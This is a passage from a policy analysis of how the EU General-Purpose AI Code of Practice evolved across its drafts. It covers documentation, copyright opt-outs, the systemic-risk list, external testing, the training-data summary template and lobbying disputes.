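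The European Commission's press release for that draft, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), named the consultation and the provider workshop as its two sources. At the end of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Chairs cited "stakeholder consultation input from nearly 430 submissions", the workshop, existing best practices, international agreements such as the G7's code of conduct and, "most importantly, the AI Act itself".

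The Chairs did not tie any measure to a consultation result or simply turn the most popular measures into commitments. Data governance had 90% support in CEPIC's record of the initial results, but the first draft lists only three kinds of safety mitigation: changes to a model's behaviour, safeguards around it, and tools that help others reduce the risk. The draft mentions data filtering only as something for providers to document. The final Code lists filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a mitigation.

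After November the Chairs had newer evidence to weigh alongside the consultation. They received 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's text of the third. Only Plenary participants and observers could comment on the drafts, but they had clauses to criticise, which the consultation's respondents did not. The Chairs held workshops with providers in each round, and they also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament. From the second draft onwards they added notes that explain their changes and refer to feedback on the previous draft.

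In the consultation, the AI Office asked for indicators to measure whether signatories kept their commitments, but this question had little lasting effect. The second draft contained dozens of indicators. The Chairs removed them all from the third draft and told participants not to expect any in the final Code. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

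### Documentation of models

About half of the respondents in CEPIC's record ticked three basic items: a model's intended tasks, its licence, and the format of its inputs and outputs. The final Code requires signatories to document all three, as the first draft did. This is poor evidence that the consultation influenced the Code, because the Act's annexes already required them.

The Chairs had more freedom over how much detail to require and who should see it. Under the first draft, both the authorities and downstream providers would learn what share of the training data came from each type of source, but under the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), only the authorities would. The Chairs also added items for the authorities, including the names of web crawlers, the organisations managing the people who create or label data, and the steps taken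 to deal with personal data and child sexual abuse material.

The third draft put all the documentation into one Model Documentation Form. Providers would give downstream companies the part meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office would have to ask for its part, state the legal basis and purpose, and request only what it strictly needed. National authorities would have to go through the AI Office. The final Code keeps the form and normally gives providers 14 days to answer a downstream company that needs more information. It also encourages providers to consider publishing the documentation.

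CEPIC's figures do not show whether a majority wanted these extra details, or wanted the public to see them.

### Copyright and rights reservations

Nobody reported the consultation's results on copyright policy or opt-out technology, so the drafts can't be judged against a known majority view. However, the European Commission's first draft refers to the same three levels of opt-out as the questionnaire. The AI Office had asked about opt-outs at the level of a website, at the level of a single work, and through services that collect them. In the draft, signatories would make "best efforts" to follow signals at "source and/or work level", and the Chairs encouraged tools that work at "aggregate level". The Chairs may have taken these levels from the answers, but the AI Office also gave them legal and organisational support, so its staff could have supplied the wording.

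Every version requires signatories' crawlers to obey robots.txt. The rule on other signals changed more. The Chairs dropped the aggregate level from the second draft. In the third, they limited the duty to signals from a cross-industry standard, or widely adopted signals that rightsholders, providers and others had generally agreed on in EU-level talks. The final Code has similar limits but replaces "best efforts" with a commitment to identify and follow the qualifying signals, so the duty is firmer but covers fewer signals. The limits resemble COMMUNIA's request for a small set of standards, though the Code does not create the public register COMMUNIA also wanted.

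The final Code gives rightsholders less protection than the drafts did on datasets that providers obtain from others. The first draft asked providers to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for a dataset. The second went further and asked them to seek assurances from the supplier, check whether these were plausible, and examine random samples if the assurances were insufficient, as with many public datasets. The third only asked them to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers behind a dataset had followed robots.txt. The final Code has no separate measure on such datasets, so a provider whose own crawler obeys every opt-out can still train on a collection whose compiler ignored them. This would not breach a specific measure of the Code, although copyright law still applies.

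The Code became stricter on output that infringes copyright. The first draft encouraged providers, except small firms, to avoid overfitting, which makes a model more likely to reproduce its training material. The third draft asked for "reasonable efforts" against memorisation that repeatedly leads to infringing output. The final Code requires signatories to put appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards in place against such output. It also requires them to accept complaints from rightsholders, which the first draft had only encouraged.

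### The systemic-risk taxonomy

The list of risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess became shorter:

| Version | Risks every such signatory must assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research and development; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories may add others, such as major accidents and privacy infringements |
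| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Signatories must consider others, including accidents, privacy infringements and child sexual abuse material |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Signatories must add a risk if it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities; discrimination is now in this group |
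| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must follow a set process to identify others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole |

The Chairs moved automated AI research into the entry on loss of human oversight, which became "loss of control" again in the third draft. Discrimination no longer had a guaranteed place on the list. In their note on the change, the Chairs wrote that they had focused the list on risks specific to the most capable models. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation dealt with them better.

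This argument is reasonable for a recruitment tool that rejects women, because the Act has separate rules for such high-risk systems, but it is weaker for the model the tool is built on. The Chairs had themselves warned in the European Commission's second draft that one model could pass illegal discriminatory patterns on to many downstream systems. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to the Commission that the third draft made assessing several such risks voluntary. The final Code partly addresses their objection. Signatories must now look for risks to fundamental rights, but they still decide whether a given risk is systemic for their model.

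The Code cut harmful bias and discrimination from the list the AI Office had proposed in the questionnaire. The tick-box answers cannot have prompted the cut, since respondents had no option to say the list was too long. Comments may have contributed. The Center for Data Innovation and SIIA had asked for a narrower focus, although Homo Digitalis had wanted a wider one.

### External assessment

According to press accounts, providers and other respondents had disagreed about third-party audits. The first draft was closer to the other respondents' position. Under it, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", though the Chairs asked participants when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive.

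The second draft limited the duty to cases where the provider could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The Chairs explained that providers had called the market for evaluators immature, thought outside assessment could be onerous and feared "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other stakeholders had kept calling for mandatory testing. Providers could disagree with an assessor's conclusions if they recorded the disagreement in their report to the AI Office.

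In the European Commission's third draft, the Chairs required outside assessment of every systemic risk that a provider identified, except for models that were derived from a safe model or were at least as safe as a comparable one already on the market. They delayed this requirement until November 2025 to give providers time to find assessors. A provider could reject assessors who refused to protect its trade secrets. If it found no suitable assessor, it had to account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

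The final Code keeps this structure. The provider must have independent external evaluators test the model unless it is similarly safe to another model, or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified. The provider must also give external evaluators free access to the model after release. The Chairs had reported few objections to testing after release.

All of this concerns tests of models. Proposals for auditing the companies themselves were much less successful. The second draft listed a positive assessment by an external auditor as one possible indicator that a provider was following its own safety framework, but that indicator was dropped with the rest. The final Code therefore gives the other stakeholders much of what they wanted on testing, while providers largely avoided compulsory outside audits of their internal management.

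### The training-data summary

The consultation was more directly connected to the template for the training-data summary, because the AI Office wrote the questions, collected the answers and prepared the template. When it published the second draft of the Code, it promised to propose a template in early 2025, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). In January it showed its preliminary ideas to the Plenary's participants and accepted comments on the template's structure and elements until the 31st. On its web page about the Code, the Commission cited both the consultation and these comments as input and said it planned to adopt the template in the second quarter.

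The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025. Its headings closely follow the categories in question 7: public datasets, licensed material, other data from third parties, scraped content, user data and synthetic data. It therefore includes all three kinds of source that CEPIC recorded as having 70% to 80% support. Providers must also name their large public datasets, although CADE had reported that they were reluctant to share information about open datasets.

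The template requires less detail. A provider lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of material taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed works, a provider says whether it has agreements with rightsholders and what types of content they cover, but need not name the rightsholders.

This is close to COMMUNIA's list of top domains, without the weights, and much less complete than the full list SAA had requested. Large sites supply much of the text on the web, so the top 10% of domains may account for most of a provider's scraped data, but the list leaves out the other 90%.

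### The dispute over providers' access

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, criticised the drafting process in *Coded for Privileged Access*. They argued that the largest technology companies had used their workshops with the Chairs to weaken the Code, while civil society had fewer opportunities to discuss it.

Before this criticism, the AI Office had justified the workshops in its October 2024 announcement by calling providers the main addressees of the Code under Article 56. This is a good reason to ask providers which measures are workable, especially since they could refuse to sign a voluntary Code, but a less convincing reason to give other groups no equivalent meetings in the early rounds. The Chairs did not announce plans for extra workshops with civil society and downstream industry until the third draft, according to the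 European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the workshops changed the Code. Participants met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and the AI Office promised the Plenary only "high-level" minutes. The companies in the workshops could also comment in writing and speak in the working groups.

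The Chairs' notes show that providers influenced the text by some route. The second draft would have made signatories check every six months whether they were following their safety frameworks. "Many stakeholders, in particular providers" objected to the paperwork, and the Chairs removed this check from the European Commission's third draft. Other requests made the Code stricter. Participants said 12 months was too short a time for providers to keep records of serious incidents, and the Chairs extended it to 36 months.

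The changes after March 2025 are harder to trace. The US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the Code, and the Chairs did not publish a fourth draft for comment. The measure on third-party datasets disappeared during these months. Any explanation that credits the consultation, the provider workshops or US opposition alone would be a guess.

### Disputes since July 2025

Meta refused to sign the final Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. At the end of July 2025, a large coalition of rightsholder organisations said that the Code and the template failed to protect their members' works.

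The Code had also left open which opt-out signals signatories must obey besides robots.txt. From December 2025 into January 2026, the Commission consulted on which machine-readable protocols were technically workable and widely used by rightsholders. It planned to publish a list of those that had general agreement. The choice matters most to authors who do not control the websites that show their work. They will gain little from the firmer wording of the final Code if the list contains only signals set by website owners. Signatories' crawlers will also have to check for signals attached to individual works if the list includes them.

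A revision could reopen the other disputes. The Commission intends to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review would take place by summer 2027. Signatories would have to agree to any new version before it applied to them, as the Chairs noted in the preamble to the third draft.
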